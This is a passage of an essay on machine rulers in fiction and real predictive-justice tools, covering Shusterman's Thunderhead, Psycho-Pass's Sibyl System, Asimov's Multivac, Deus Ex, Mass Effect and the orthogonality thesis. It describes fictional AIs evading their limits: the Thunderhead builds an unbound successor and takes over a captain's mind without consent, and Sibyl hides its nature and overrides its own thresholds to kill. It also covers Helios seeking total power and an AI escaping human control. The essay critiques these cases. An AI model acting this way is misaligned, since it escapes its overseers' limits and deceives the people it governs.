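value of a limit = P(ruler is wrong) × harm the limit prevents − P(ruler is right) × good the limit prevents.

Limits on rulers exist because rulers can be wrong. Shusterman stipulates that the Thunderhead never is, so a limit on it prevents no mistakes and can only do damage. His characters can't know this, so it is still reasonable for them to want the rule that limits it, but a reader who accepts his premise will naturally wish that the Thunderhead would break that rule.

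Shusterman offers another reason for restraint that doesn't depend on the ruler making mistakes. He told Publishers Weekly that the Thunderhead gradually realizes humanity must be allowed to fail to grow. This may well be a good reason to leave people some serious decisions, but it is a less convincing reason to let Goddard continue, because the people he permanently kills can't grow.

In GeekMom's *Neal Shusterman* (2018), the interviewer told Shusterman that the Thunderhead was patronizing and loved people only when they did what it thought right. He disagreed, saying that it loves humanity unconditionally and by definition will never hurt us, because "otherwise it's just another evil AI". His novels leave more room for doubt. In *Surrender to the Momentum*, the first chapter of *The Toll*, the Thunderhead lets former agents kidnap Greyson at night, and he breaks his arm trying to get away.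 It tells him afterwards that the kidnapping had to be real to look real, and that he was never in any danger. Greyson thinks it doesn't understand that terror is just as awful when there turns out to be nothing to fear.

### How the trilogy ends

The Thunderhead finally gets around its oldest promise by building another mind, Cirrus. According to SuperSummary's *The Toll*, this new version of the Thunderhead is free of the pacts made with the founders and is allowed to revive people whom scythes have gleaned. The agents in the Pacific have built 42 spaceships. The Thunderhead fills them with living crews and the bodies of Tonists, members of a religious sect that Goddard has been massacring. Cirrus will revive the dead as colonists on other planets.

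The Thunderhead itself never revives anyone a scythe has gleaned, so it keeps its word to the end. One could argue that the pacts covered only life on Earth, which the colonists are leaving. But a ruler that can make a successor without its limits isn't really limited, even if it physically can't break the rule itself. The founders would have needed to forbid it to build such a successor or help anyone else build one.

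People, not the Thunderhead, end the scythes' rule. Faraday, who turns out to be alive, helps set off the founders' fail-safe, which destroys the diamonds in the scythes' rings and releases diseases that will kill 5% of the population every twenty years. A few scythes remain to end the suffering of the sick. The founders suspected that the scythes might go bad and prepared an enforced limit on them, but they built nothing similar for the Thunderhead.

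Near the end, the Thunderhead briefly takes over the mind of a ship's captain named Jerico, without asking, to learn what being human is like. Greyson, who hopes for a future with Jerico, stops speaking to the Thunderhead, which is the only way he can punish it.

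## Can a machine justly judge people by what they might do?

The founders in Shusterman's trilogy barred the Thunderhead from killing because nobody could show that it had a conscience. In *Psycho-Pass*, an animated television series that began in 2012, Japan by contrast lets a machine called the Sibyl System decide who is dangerous enough to lock up or kill, often before the person has done anything. The story takes place in the twenty-second century, when Japan has cut itself off from a world at war. Most people there seem content. SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* names Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report" (1956), in which police arrest people for future murders, as a major influence.

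### From scan to sentence

Scanners in the streets and on patrolling drones read each citizen's mental state all day long. From these readings Sibyl computes a Hue, a colour that reflects stress, and a Crime Coefficient, a number for how likely the person is to commit a crime. The police carry a gun called a Dominator, which takes a fresh reading of whoever is in front of it. A fan encyclopaedia, in Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*, gives the thresholds:

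- Below 100, the trigger locks.
- From 100 to 299, the person counts as a "latent criminal" and the gun stuns them.
- Above that, the gun kills.

Latent criminals get no trial at any stage. They go into isolation until Sibyl decides what role they may have in society. Some become Enforcers, who hunt other latent criminals under the supervision of an Inspector with a clean reading. The same scans influence everyone's schooling, career, chances of promotion and choice of partner, according to Psycho-Pass Wiki.

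In the first episode, a man whom Sibyl has just flagged decides his future is over, so he kidnaps and rapes a woman. An Enforcer named Kogami kills him. By then the woman is so frightened that her Crime Coefficient has passed the lethal threshold, and Kogami aims at her too. Akane Tsunemori, an Inspector on her first day, stuns Kogami and talks to the woman until her Crime Coefficient drops below the lethal threshold, which lets a colleague stun the woman instead of killing her.

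The woman plainly hasn't become a criminal. Sibyl's number seems to respond largely to distress, which victims feel at least as much as attackers do. It also misses people who do harm calmly or without knowing it. *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a secret organisation in the third season that splits its crimes into small errands for vulnerable people, many of them immigrants. They don't know what they are contributing to, and their Hues stay clear. Real courts also consider states of mind, but they ask what someone meant by a particular act, while Sibyl can judge people who haven't done anything.

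### A judge made of exceptions

The villain of the first season, Shogo Makishima, murders Akane's friend in front of her. Akane's Dominator won't fire because his Crime Coefficient stays low even while he kills. The series calls such people criminally asymptomatic.

When the police capture Makishima, their chief tells him that Sibyl is a network of human brains, all from criminally asymptomatic people. The chief is an artificial body that the brains take turns using. The brain now talking to Makishima belonged to a man who committed a notorious series of murders three years earlier. It invites Makishima to join. He refuses because he would rather play the game than umpire it, and he escapes.

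Sibyl argues that minds like these make up for weaknesses in the system because ordinary feelings don't sway them. Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked* objects that Sibyl excuses these people's crimes for the sake of what their brains can contribute, while it condemns everyone else before they act. There is also a more technical problem, because the test is wrong when it gives a murderer a clean reading, and Sibyl has made judges of the people its test got wrong.

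Sibyl's judgments may still be right, since a brain that nobody can scan might read other people accurately. But citizens would need some other reason to trust the judges, such as their past conduct or an outside review, and they can't ask for either because they don't know that the judges exist. When an Enforcer named Kagari finds the brains, the chief overrides a Dominator's settings and shoots him. So the thresholds bind only the police, since Sibyl can change them at any time. They are a self-imposed limit, like the Thunderhead's rule about scythes, but Sibyl keeps to its limit much less faithfully.

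### Makishima against Akane

Makishima thinks people who let a machine choose their work and decide who is good have stopped using their wills, and that a life without will isn't worth much. To prove it, his associates hand out helmets that copy the low readings of innocent bystanders. The wearers rob and kill in the open, and soon other citizens are attacking people and claiming self-defence. The violence supports his view up to a point, since the public has had no practice in judging danger for itself, but it supports Sibyl at least as well, because it shows what happens when the scans fail. Makishima's victims also get no say in his experiment. SF Encyclopedia calls his arguments sound and his methods despicable, and notes Kogami's suspicion that he really resents a system that cannot see him.

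Sibyl later tells Akane the truth, expecting her to accept that the country needs it even if she can't call it just. She accepts this with disgust. She offers to take Makishima alive if Sibyl cancels an order to execute Kogami, who has left the police to hunt Makishima, but Kogami kills Makishima before she can capture him. Akane tells Sibyl that somebody will pull its plug one day, then goes back to work and keeps its secret, because Japan could not cope if the system stopped tomorrow.

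In a speech that Siddiqui quotes, she says, "The Law doesn't protect people. People protect the law." She means that law consists of everything people have felt and done in trying to live decently, so it lasts only while they keep trying. The idea is attractive but hard to reconcile with her silence. People who don't know who is making the law can't protect or repair it, and they won't vote to shut its maker down.

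Akane does have an excuse for keeping the secret. In the second season, people playing a phone game unknowingly steer armed drones that kill strangers. The police decide to show the players what they have done, over a junior Inspector's objection that the shock will raise their Crime Coefficients. If the whole country learned that murderers had been judging it, the shock could push thousands of people over the threshold, and the Dominators would treat them all as criminals. By punishing distress, Sibyl has made it dangerous to tell people the truth about it. This danger is a better reason to disable the guns before telling anyone than to keep the secret forever.

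### Can a group have a Crime Coefficient?

In the second season (2014), Sibyl itself comes under judgment. Kirito Kamui is the only survivor of a plane crash. A surgeon rebuilt him with parts of 184 other victims, including parts of seven brains, and Sibyl's scanners can't register him because they look for a single person. He tries to make Sibyl either accept that some people are beyond its judgment or start judging collectives, which would include Sibyl itself.

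Sibyl takes the second option. It authorises a reading for groups, recognises Kamui, and destroys some of its brains to lower its own reading. This is a real concession that Colossus would never have made. But Sibyl chooses which brains to destroy, calculates its own reading, and tells the public nothing. As Siddiqui points out, ordinary citizens still have no part in deciding how the system judges.

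Judging groups also raises a question that the series doesn't settle, which is how to combine the readings. Suppose nine people in a room each have a Crime Coefficient of 40 and a tenth has 350. The average is

(9 × 40 + 350) ÷ 10 = 71,

so a gun that used the average would lock, and the dangerous man would be safe in his crowd. A gun that used the highest reading would kill all ten. Sibyl already averages the readings of each city block, but only to raise an alarm. Nine harmless people lose nothing by that, whereas they could lose everything if the group's score became a verdict. By the film *Psycho-Pass: Providence* (2023), Sibyl has a Conflict Coefficient for judging whether whole communities are likely to fight. Kamui wanted to make Sibyl answerable, and one result was that it could now judge more people at once.

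### One hundred offenders in a million

Suppose Sibyl had no secret and a much better scanner. It would still face a problem of arithmetic, because serious crime is rare. Take 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom will commit a serious crime, and a test that is 99% accurate for offenders and for everyone else. It catches

99% of 100 = 99 offenders,

but it also wrongly flags

1% of 999,900 = 9,999 people who would never have offended.

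The share of flagged people who would have offended is therefore

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

Statisticians call the 100 in a million the base rate, and people who hear "99% accurate" tend to forget about it. For even half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Killing everyone it flagged would mean about 101 innocent deaths for each offender stopped, while a friendly phone call to all 10,098 people might well be justified.

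Continuous scanning can increase the harm from false flags. If a new random 1% of innocent people were wrongly flagged each day, an innocent person's chance of getting through a year without a flag would be 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. Real errors would mostly fall on the same anxious people, so far fewer people would be flagged over the year, but those people would keep being flagged for as long as the scanning continued.

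The result depends on what share of the people tested will offend. If half of a million people will offend, the same test would flag 495,000 offenders and 5,000 others, and 99% of its flags would be right. A tool that works tolerably well on people with long criminal records can therefore be useless when it tests everyone, as Sibyl does.

### A prediction that nobody can check

If the police detain everyone the test flags, they can no longer find out how accurate it is. A detained person who commits no crime might have been harmless all along, or detention might have prevented the crime.

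In the first year, officials could still tell from the totals that most detainees would not have committed a crime, because crimes would fall by 99 while detentions rose by 10,098. After a few decades, nobody would clearly remember the old crime rate or know how it would have changed. Officials could then claim that without the system there would be ten thousand serious crimes a year, and none of the figures they collected would disprove this.

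They could release a random sample of flagged people and watch what happened. Of 1,000 people released, about ten would offend if the test worked as described. But each of the ten would have a victim, and the official who signed the release would have to explain it to the victim's family, so nobody is likely to try. The trial would also mislead if the people released knew they had been flagged, because that knowledge could drive some of them to crime and make the test look more accurate than it is. The man in the first episode went through with his crime because Sibyl had already written him off.

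Sibyl's judgments are even harder to check because they have no time limit. A latent criminal can live for fifty years without committing a crime and still not prove Sibyl wrong, because Sibyl only judged that the person had a tendency toward crime.

### Multivac's list of tomorrow's crimes

More than half a century earlier, Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* (1958) imagined a predictor that does set dates. Multivac, a computer the size of Washington, holds a file on every adult and each day projects all four billion sets of facts one day ahead. Every morning it lists particular crimes with their probabilities, and officers step in before they happen. Someone planning to steal from a bank may just get a call telling him not to. This system is fairer than Sibyl, partly because it concerns acts and its predictions expire after a day.

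The officials spoil it. Bernard Gulliman, who chairs the board in charge, wants to be the first to finish his year without a single murder. His staff are therefore afraid to tell him about a worse crime on the list, which has a probability of 12.3%. They put the suspect, a mild Baltimore man named Joseph Manners, under observation and then under house arrest, and the probability rises to 17.3%. When they arrest him, it reaches 22.4%. Manners protests that the law requires him to have done something first, but nobody will tell him what he is supposed to be planning.

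The prediction refers to Manners's sixteen-year-old son, Ben, who has no separate file because Multivac keeps none on anyone under eighteen. Ben has planned nothing either. He goes to a public Multivac booth to ask how he can help his father, and the machine sends him to Washington with instructions to pull a lever that would burn out its circuits. Guards stop him just in time. An official then asks Multivac what it wants most, and it answers, "I want to die."

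The prediction was coming true only because the officials acted on it. The rising probability was a clue, but the two officials handling the case couldn't explain it. One guessed that Manners had accomplices who now had to strike at once, and the other replied that accomplices would have scattered instead. The officials could at least see from the figures whether their actions were helping. The probability fell once they started looking for Ben, and it was under 4% by the time they caught him. Multivac could plot its own destruction but could not yet leave the plot off its list, and one official expected it to learn. After that, the only people able to check Multivac would depend on it for their evidence.

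### Risk scores in real courts

Probation services have used statistical predictions of reoffending for many years, and a Dutch case shows how one can go wrong without anyone intending harm. In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate reported in *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* that OxRec, an algorithm the probation service used, had contained swapped formulas and had never predicted reoffending properly. The inspectorate calculated that the service had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations. According to the government's answers to questions in the lower house of parliament, the faults in OxRec, which researchers in Oxford developed, affected about 21% of assessments for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending.

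OxRec differs from Sibyl in how its scores are used. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* explains that the probation service advises prosecutors and judges, who make the decision. The people OxRec scores are suspects or convicted offenders, so the base rate is far higher than in the general population. An outside body could also recalculate the scores and publish its findings. The service stopped using OxRec on 12 February, and the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid plans to bring it back once it is repaired.

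A human decision-maker is not a complete safeguard, because a judge who receives a wrong score has no obvious way of noticing the error. The European Union's AI Act still relies a good deal on one. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal, explains that the Act treats AI for predicting offending as high-risk and forbids it in some cases, such as when no human makes the final assessment. Sibyl would be hard to classify under this rule because its Inspectors control only part of the decision. An Inspector can decline to fire, and in the third season's concluding film one refuses a direct order to kill and Sibyl accepts an arrest instead. But no Inspector can fire when Sibyl has locked the gun, as Akane found with Makishima.

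OxRec resembles Sibyl most in its inputs, which include a person's income and a score for their neighbourhood. The inspectorate warned that using these might discriminate indirectly. The government replied in the Tweede Kamer that such factors do correlate with reoffending and that using them can be justified under strict conditions. Both may be right, since a factor that improves forecasts on average can still count against someone for living in a neighbourhood they can't afford to leave.

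A British project comes closer to Sibyl's ambition. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, along with documents on a Homicide Prediction Project that it had obtained through freedom of information requests. One police force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch says that these people included victims and witnesses, and that the ministry expected markers of mental health, addiction and self-harm to be powerful predictors. GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers* reports that officials insisted they had used data only from people with at least one conviction. Both accounts could be true, since a victim may also have a conviction, but they give very different impressions of who was in the data.

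The documents mention "future operationalisation", which suggests that the tool was still at the research stage. If the ministry uses it, the base rate will matter much more than it does for OxRec. Many convicted people reoffend, but very few ever kill anyone, so even an accurate tool would mostly flag people who never would. Being flagged might justify an extra visit from a probation officer, but it would hardly justify a longer sentence.

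## What do players choose when a game offers rule by AI?

In *Psycho-Pass*, Akane Tsunemori learns what the Sibyl System is and lets it keep governing a country that doesn't know. A few video games put the player in a similar position, deciding alone and for everyone whether a machine should rule. The best known are Ion Storm's *Deus Ex* (2000) and BioWare's *Mass Effect 3* (2012). The only count of players' choices from a developer is a poor guide to whether anyone wants AI government.

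### Three offers at Area 51

In *Deus Ex*, the player controls JC Denton, a government agent in 2052 with microscopic machines in his body. The billionaire Bob Page plans to merge with Helios, an AI connected to the world's communications, and rule alone. Three parties want Denton to stop him, and PC Gamer's *The Deus Ex decision* quotes their offers.

Tracer Tong wants Denton to blow up the hub that carries all electronic communication. Tong thinks someone will always control the world as long as technology has a global reach, and he would accept a dark age of city-states small enough for citizens to understand their government. Morgan Everett, who leads a secret elite called the Illuminati, wants Page dead and the hub intact, and he promises a "compassionate conspiracy". Helios wants to merge with Denton rather than Page. It can hear and process everything, but it needs a human's understanding.

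Helios also argues, as *The Same Wound, Two Outcomes* paraphrases it, that people invented checks and balances because they knew they were unfit to govern themselves without such limits. Handing power to a better decision-maker would then only continue what they began. Denton answers that people gain something by struggling through their disagreements.

Helios is largely right about why checks and balances exist. But checks and balances deal with unfit rulers by making sure that none of them holds all the power, and Helios is asking for all of it. Its case therefore depends on not having the faults they guard against. Saracen's *Intellectual Video-Gaming* (2008) quotes a fan site's view that Helios doesn't have them, because it lacks human ambition and Denton would add an understanding of human needs, making the pair a "computerized Platonic philosopher king". Yet Helios sounds quite ambitious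 when it tells Denton that it doesn't wish to wait for Page and that together they can administer the world.

### Morpheus and the smiling guests

Players who explore Everett's house earlier in the game can talk to Morpheus, a prototype surveillance AI. According to Deus Ex Wiki, Everett keeps it as a parlour trick to tell his guests about themselves. Morpheus tells Denton that people enjoy being watched, and that it has recorded their smiles. It says God used to satisfy their need to be observed and understood, and data-mining can now do the same. Denton says nobody will ever worship software that peers at them through a camera. Morpheus replies that people want judgment, and that without this desire no group would hold together.

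The evidence for this is thin. Everett's guests smiled when Morpheus described them, but Everett keeps it cut off from the network, so it couldn't act on what it knew about them, and they could go home afterwards. People may well enjoy that kind of attention and still object when the machine also decides where they can work. But Morpheus does identify something the other offers lack. Tong and Everett have no plan to make anyone feel understood, and a ruler that did so might meet very little resistance.

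### Consulting every mind

The sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War* (2003), is set about twenty years later and treats all three endings as having happened. Denton wrecked the network, merged with Helios and meant to rebuild society with the Illuminati. But according to the official guide, as quoted on Deus Ex Wiki, the merger went wrong and left him in something like a coma. Tong's dark age produced powerful corporations, which kept the rich in protected enclaves beside the slums.

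A new hero, Alex Denton, has to choose again. JC, now awake and speaking for Helios, makes a more ambitious offer, to link everyone's minds to the AI with microscopic machines. In this ending, according to *The end of the world as we know it* (2009), Helios takes in everyone's emotions, desires and needs, and no longer has to govern by general laws because it knows its citizens better than they know themselves. JC promises the first true democracy, but according to Tropedia's *Deus Ex* page, players still argue over whether it is really total control.

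The promise has some substance. Elections ask people a crude question every few years, while Helios would consult them constantly, including those who never vote. But knowing what everyone wants doesn't determine what to do. Suppose Helios consulted humanity on the three offers from the first game and found three equal groups with these preferences, best first:

- Helios, the Illuminati, the dark age
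- the Illuminati, the dark age, Helios
- the dark age, Helios, the Illuminati

Two-thirds prefer Helios to the Illuminati, two-thirds prefer the Illuminati to the dark age, and two-thirds prefer the dark age to Helios. Whatever Helios picks, a large majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and reading minds more accurately doesn't remove it. Helios could measure how strongly people feel, which a ballot can't do, but it would then have to decide whether a fanatic's preference counts for more than a mild one. Its citizens would have no say in that rule unless Helios consulted them, and then the same problem could recur.

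Helios would also change the minds it consults. JC wants to correct the flaws in human nature and make everyone equal in body and mind. When Alex asks whether controlling people's emotions is freedom, JC asks in return whether a child born into poverty by chance is free. That is a good point about poverty, but it doesn't answer Alex's question. A ruler that can adjust what people want can always make them approve of its rule, whereas the Minds of the Culture would at least have to persuade them.

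JC may be an example of this himself. In the first game he tells Isaac, a bartender in Hong Kong, that the strength of the separation of powers is that it acknowledges people's petty ambitions. Isaac replies that a system designed around people's worst qualities will produce leaders who have them. After the merger, JC calls the West's pride in its separate agencies comical and largely sides with Isaac. He may have changed his mind after years of thought, but Helios wanted a human partner for his independent understanding, and JC now agrees with Helios.

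### An interested adviser

In *Mass Effect 3*, Commander Shepard fights the Reapers, enormous machines that wipe out advanced civilisations in every cycle of galactic history. At the end, Shepard meets the Catalyst, the AI that directs them, which explains Shepard's options. The original game had three endings, which many players hated. According to Uncanny Magazine's *Trash Fantasias, or Why Mass Effect 3's Ending Was Bad Actually*, one player complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. BioWare's Extended Cut, released later in 2012, added scenes and a fourth ending, in which Shepard refuses the Catalyst's options.

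| Ending | What happens | What the player has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | The Reapers die, along with all other synthetic life | That nobody will build machines as dangerous again |
| Control | Shepard dies, and a mind modelled on Shepard's commands the Reapers | That this mind will keep Shepard's values however long it rules |
| Synthesis | All organic and synthetic life merges | That this will end the conflict, and that people can live with a change nobody asked them about |
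| Refuse | The Reapers win the war | That some later civilisation will do better |

Control is the ending closest to rule by a benevolent machine, and the game includes a warning about it. The Illusive Man, who wanted to control the Reapers, has just turned out to be under their control. Refusing to choose an ending leads to extinction, which fits Munkittrick's (2011) argument in *The Human Future Remains Unchosen*, an essay on a later *Deus Ex* game, that failing to choose is itself a choice with consequences.

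The first three endings also require the player to believe the Catalyst. It has been running the slaughter, it plainly favours Synthesis, and Shepard can't check anything it claims. Some fans thought the whole scene was an attempt to brainwash Shepard. Others replied that a brainwasher would hardly offer Shepard the chance to destroy the Reapers. That is a good argument against a crude lie but a weaker one against subtler steering, since the Catalyst chooses what to emphasise and makes sure Shepard knows that Destroy will kill friendly machines too. *Deus Ex* comes closer to Bostrom's remedy of comparing several oracles. Each of its advisers wants something different, so the player hears objections to each plan.

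### What BioWare counted

There seems to be no reliable figure for how many players would accept rule by an AI. The closest data are statistics BioWare released for its annual fan celebration in November 2021, covering *Mass Effect: Legendary Edition*, the remastered trilogy released earlier that year. *Player Choices in Mass Effect* (Dygas, 2021) reports that 45% of players chose Destroy, 30% Synthesis, 17% Control and 8% refusal.

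The main result depends on how one groups the endings. Only 17% of players put a machine in charge, but 47% chose either Control or Synthesis, slightly more than chose Destroy. The news reports also give no sample size. BioWare's earlier figures, from July 2021, left out the endings and had similar gaps. Kotaku Australia pointed out that those figures didn't separate newcomers from people who had finished the trilogy a dozen times, or make clear whether one account could count more than once.

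Repeat players could distort the result badly. Windows Central's *The Mass Effect Legendary Edition stats prove gamers are softies at heart* guesses that many people play again to take their second-favourite options. Suppose 1,000 people finish the game and 700 of them choose Destroy. If 550 of the 1,000 then play again and pick one of the other endings to see what happens, Destroy's share of all the endings is

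700 ÷ (1,000 + 550) ≈ 45%,

which matches BioWare's figure, although 70% of players chose Destroy when they first had to decide.

Another choice in *Mass Effect 3* shows how much a count can move while preferences stay the same. The geth, a race of machines, are at war with the quarians, who built them, and Shepard can save either side or sometimes make peace. In BioWare's 2013 figures, 37% saved the geth and 27% the quarians, and Petitte, in *Mass Effect 3 by the numbers*, gives 36% for saving both. By July 2021, 80% had made peace, 11% had saved only the geth and 8% only the quarians. Players might seem to have become far more peaceable. But among those who took a side, the geth's share was

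37 ÷ (37 + 27) ≈ 58% in 2013, and 11 ÷ (11 + 8) ≈ 58% in 2021.

Rounding could hide a difference of a few points, and the players still taking sides in 2021 may have been unusual. The likelier explanation, though, is that more players could make peace and knew how. Peace depends on earlier choices, and the remaster bundles all three games. By 2021 anyone could also look up the right steps, a habit TheGamer condemned in an article titled *Looking Up Mass Effect Choices on Google Is Cheating*.

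The same figures make it hard to read Destroy as a vote against machines. In July, 91% had saved the geth, alone or with the quarians. If the July and November counts cover the same playthroughs, then at least

91% + 45% − 100% = 36%

of players saved the geth and later chose the ending that kills them. Some had probably forgotten about the geth, but many must have thought the loss worth it to be rid of the Reapers.

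Players had other reasons that had little to do with government. They had spent three games trying to destroy the Reapers, and Destroy is the only ending that hints Shepard might survive, if the player has gathered a large enough force. It also kills EDI, the AI of Shepard's ship, which gives players fond of her a reason to avoid it. *Is It Too Much to Ask That We're Allowed to Win*, a 2017 study of posts on a BioWare forum, found that players were emotionally attached to the characters and expected to see the consequences of their earlier choices. Forum posters are likely to be the players who care most about the ending, but the study records reasons, which percentages don't show.

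### Who gets the throne

The evidence for *Deus Ex* is anecdotal. Four writers at PC Gamer explained their choices, and all four disagreed. John Walker picked Tong's dark age because he saw the game as an attack on the gap between rich and poor. Tony Ellis picked the Illuminati because he wanted humans, however flawed, to control their own destiny. Tim Edwards chose a hidden scene in which everyone dances.

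Tom Francis merged with Helios. He reasoned that a dictator can go wrong only through stupidity or evil, that Helios wasn't stupid, and that he himself wasn't evil. He accepted the risk that Helios was evil and would overpower him, partly because he thought he would make a better moral compass than Everett or Page. His argument works only for the person who gets to merge, because everyone else would have to trust Francis as well as Helios without having been asked. In the 2008 forum thread *Choice*, a player turned Helios down, saying that merging felt too self-important and that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

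Control is similar, since the new commander of the Reapers is a version of the player's own Shepard. In both games, players who choose the machine ruler also choose to become it. Opinion surveys on AI in government avoid this complication because they don't offer respondents the role of ruler.

The choice also depends on which endings the developers offer. No ending in *Deus Ex* restores accountable elected governments, so a player who picks Helios has preferred it only to a secret elite and to the collapse of civilisation. Warren Spector, who directed the game, originally wanted a fourth ending in which Denton sided with Page, but the team ran out of time. In PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*, he says that his own view of the right future for humanity is irrelevant and that he wanted players to act and see the world that resulted. Players could still express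 their views only through the three endings his team finished.

### Handing over power and leaving

Players who merge with Helios are responsible for the choice themselves, whereas a reader of *Colossus* can blame the President for giving away the missiles. They also have to choose with incomplete information while interested parties try to persuade them. A novel can only describe that position. Players might also learn something about themselves, such as how easily a lifelong opponent of dictatorship can accept one that comes with a promise of good government and a leading role.

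Players who choose rule by AI don't get to live under it. *Deus Ex* ends with a short scene and a quotation from Voltaire about the need to invent God. In its sequel, the merger with Helios has failed before the story starts, and the player can put it right only in time for the closing scene. Players therefore never find out whether a government that reads every mind, even if wonderful at first, would be unbearable after ten years.

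BioWare had planned to set *Mass Effect Universe* in the same galaxy, 600 years later. Multiplayer.it's *Mass Effect Universe avrebbe fatto luce sui finali di ME3* reports that Cat Valente, one of the writers, told fans the team had worked out several ways to combine the endings of *Mass Effect 3* without making any one official. Electronic Arts, BioWare's owner, closed the studio on 21 October 2026 and cancelled the game.

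## Does greater intelligence make a ruler good?

Tom Francis, the PC Gamer writer who merged with Helios in Deus Ex, treated stupidity and evil as separate faults in a dictator. Many stories about machine rulers rest on the more hopeful belief that a mind much cleverer than ours would also be kinder. If that were true, greater intelligence would largely solve alignment, and the safest policy might be to build the cleverest machine possible.

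### What Banks believed about the Minds

Iain M. Banks came close to believing that greater intelligence makes a ruler good. In his 2010 interview with Roberts, he said that humanity might muddle its way into utopia, possibly by inventing AIs "smarter and more decent than we are". He suspected that we are too stupid and aggressive to become like the Culture unless someone removes the genes for xenophobia, if such genes exist. He added that we would also have to develop AIs and "let them be themselves", as though they would naturally be decent.

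Banks supports this in his essay on the Culture with the example of a von Neumann machine, which builds copies of itself and, if nothing stopped it, could eventually turn the whole universe into copies. He thinks that probably only humans find this frightening, because we half understand the obsession behind it. An AI would think the idea mad and, worse, boring. He argues that the pleasure of understanding lies in going from the unknown to the known, so "any self-respecting AI" would hate a uniform universe with nothing left to find out. He allows that such machines do appear now and then, probably by accident, but he expects more rounded minds to adjust the machines' software and befriend them.

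Some of the Minds' goodness, however, comes from engineering. According to the same essay, other AIs design them "within very broad parameters" to want to live, to want experience and understanding, and to enjoy their own thinking, though a small number still turn out with personality problems. Banks concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us, and suggests that their designers could do something about it.

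In *Look to Windward*, according to Fetlińska, AIs keep something of the character of the species that made them. Some civilisations tried to build AIs without any of their own values, and these "perfect AIs" almost immediately Sublimed, leaving the material universe. Banks told Roberts that Subliming is ultimately selfish, and that the Culture has put it off so that it can make the universe a better place. In his fiction, then, AIs built without inherited values leave the universe rather than become benevolent rulers.

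Fetlińska thinks the Minds look after people because they have emotions like ours. In Banks's story "Descendant", an intelligent spacesuit carries its owner's body for thirty-four days after his death, although it would have travelled faster without the body, and attributes this to sentiment. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, an online forum post, gives a less friendly explanation, which is that the Minds present at the Culture's founding locked in their own values and have kept power by strength and monitoring ever since. Either account would explain why the Minds are kind without attributing their kindness to intelligence.

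Minds rarely harm people in Banks's world. Jacobs writes that they never do, but this overlooks the *Grey Area*, the ship that torments an old officer in his dreams. With so many Minds of such different temperaments, one would expect more exceptions unless the Minds' makers had been careful.

### Four premises

Spelled out, the belief that intelligence makes a ruler good needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
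2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find them.
3. A mind that knows them is moved to act on them.
4. They favour human welfare and freedom.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. Banks seems to share the minority view. He writes in his essay that the Culture considers questions about the meaning of life meaningless, because an answer would need a moral framework beyond the only one we can comprehend.

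Banks told Roberts that the Culture's ideals are "sentient values", including empathy, altruism and the relief of suffering. But being sentient doesn't guarantee these values, since the Affront in *Excession* are sentient and enjoy cruelty. We therefore can't assume that a machine that could feel would share them without having to discover any moral truths.

In *Godseed*, Özkural (2014) defends a version of the second premise. He argues that intelligence helps an agent understand the world, including ethics, and that it is premature to assume a more intelligent machine couldn't improve its ethical knowledge. This is plausible up to a point. For example, careful argument has exposed a lot of bad reasoning in defence of slavery, and a mind that noticed every inconsistency in its views would presumably correct some of its moral views.

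But scientists also correct their mistakes by experiment. Moral mistakes are harder to detect, because a bad moral theory doesn't fail as visibly as a badly designed rocket. Aristotle was brilliant, and he defended slavery. A superintelligence might do much better, or it might reason further than anyone else from a mistaken starting point.

### The orthogonality thesis

The third premise has caused the most argument, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could know everything about morality and not care. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent needs these skills whatever it wants. A simple planner considers each action *a* and chooses the one with the highest

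expected score = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome),

where P is how likely the outcome is and U is how much the agent values it. Greater intelligence gives the planner better estimates of P and helps it think of better actions. It doesn't change U. A machine that wanted only paperclips could learn moral truths, if there are any, in the same way as it learns chemistry, and use them to predict which of its plans people would resist.

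Bostrom's thesis is easiest to accept if, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, reason alone can't give anyone a motive. But it doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if perfect rationality includes responding to moral truths, a machine could be superb at planning without being perfectly rational, and it would be just as dangerous. The thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that most clever machines, or even many of them, will be bad.

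In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers contrasts Hume's view with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, a machine that became more intelligent, and therefore more rational, might also become more moral. Chalmers leaves open which view is correct. He also discusses how to shape an AI's values and how to confine it to a simulated world, and neither would be very urgent if he were confident that Kant was right.

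In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), Steve Petersen argues that a machine with complex goals would tend to reason its way towards ethics. Nobody can specify a complicated goal in full, so the machine has to work out what its instructions mean by looking for the most coherent reading of them. It must also reconcile what it wants now with what it will want later. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between doing this and reconciling its aims with those of other agents.

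This would help with an AI that had to interpret a vague instruction to benefit humanity, but much less with a paperclip-maker, whose goal needs little interpretation. The doubtful step is from the machine's own future aims to other people's. Most of us can plan for our own retirement without caring as much about a stranger's.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the usual argument for AI danger uses the orthogonality thesis. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they point out that the argument requires a machine intelligent enough to escape human control, whose intelligence doesn't change its goals. They think this relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". A machine with general intelligence can reflect on whether its goals are worth having. One that is only skilled at achieving the goals it has can't do that, but there is much less reason to expect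 it to outwit us at everything.

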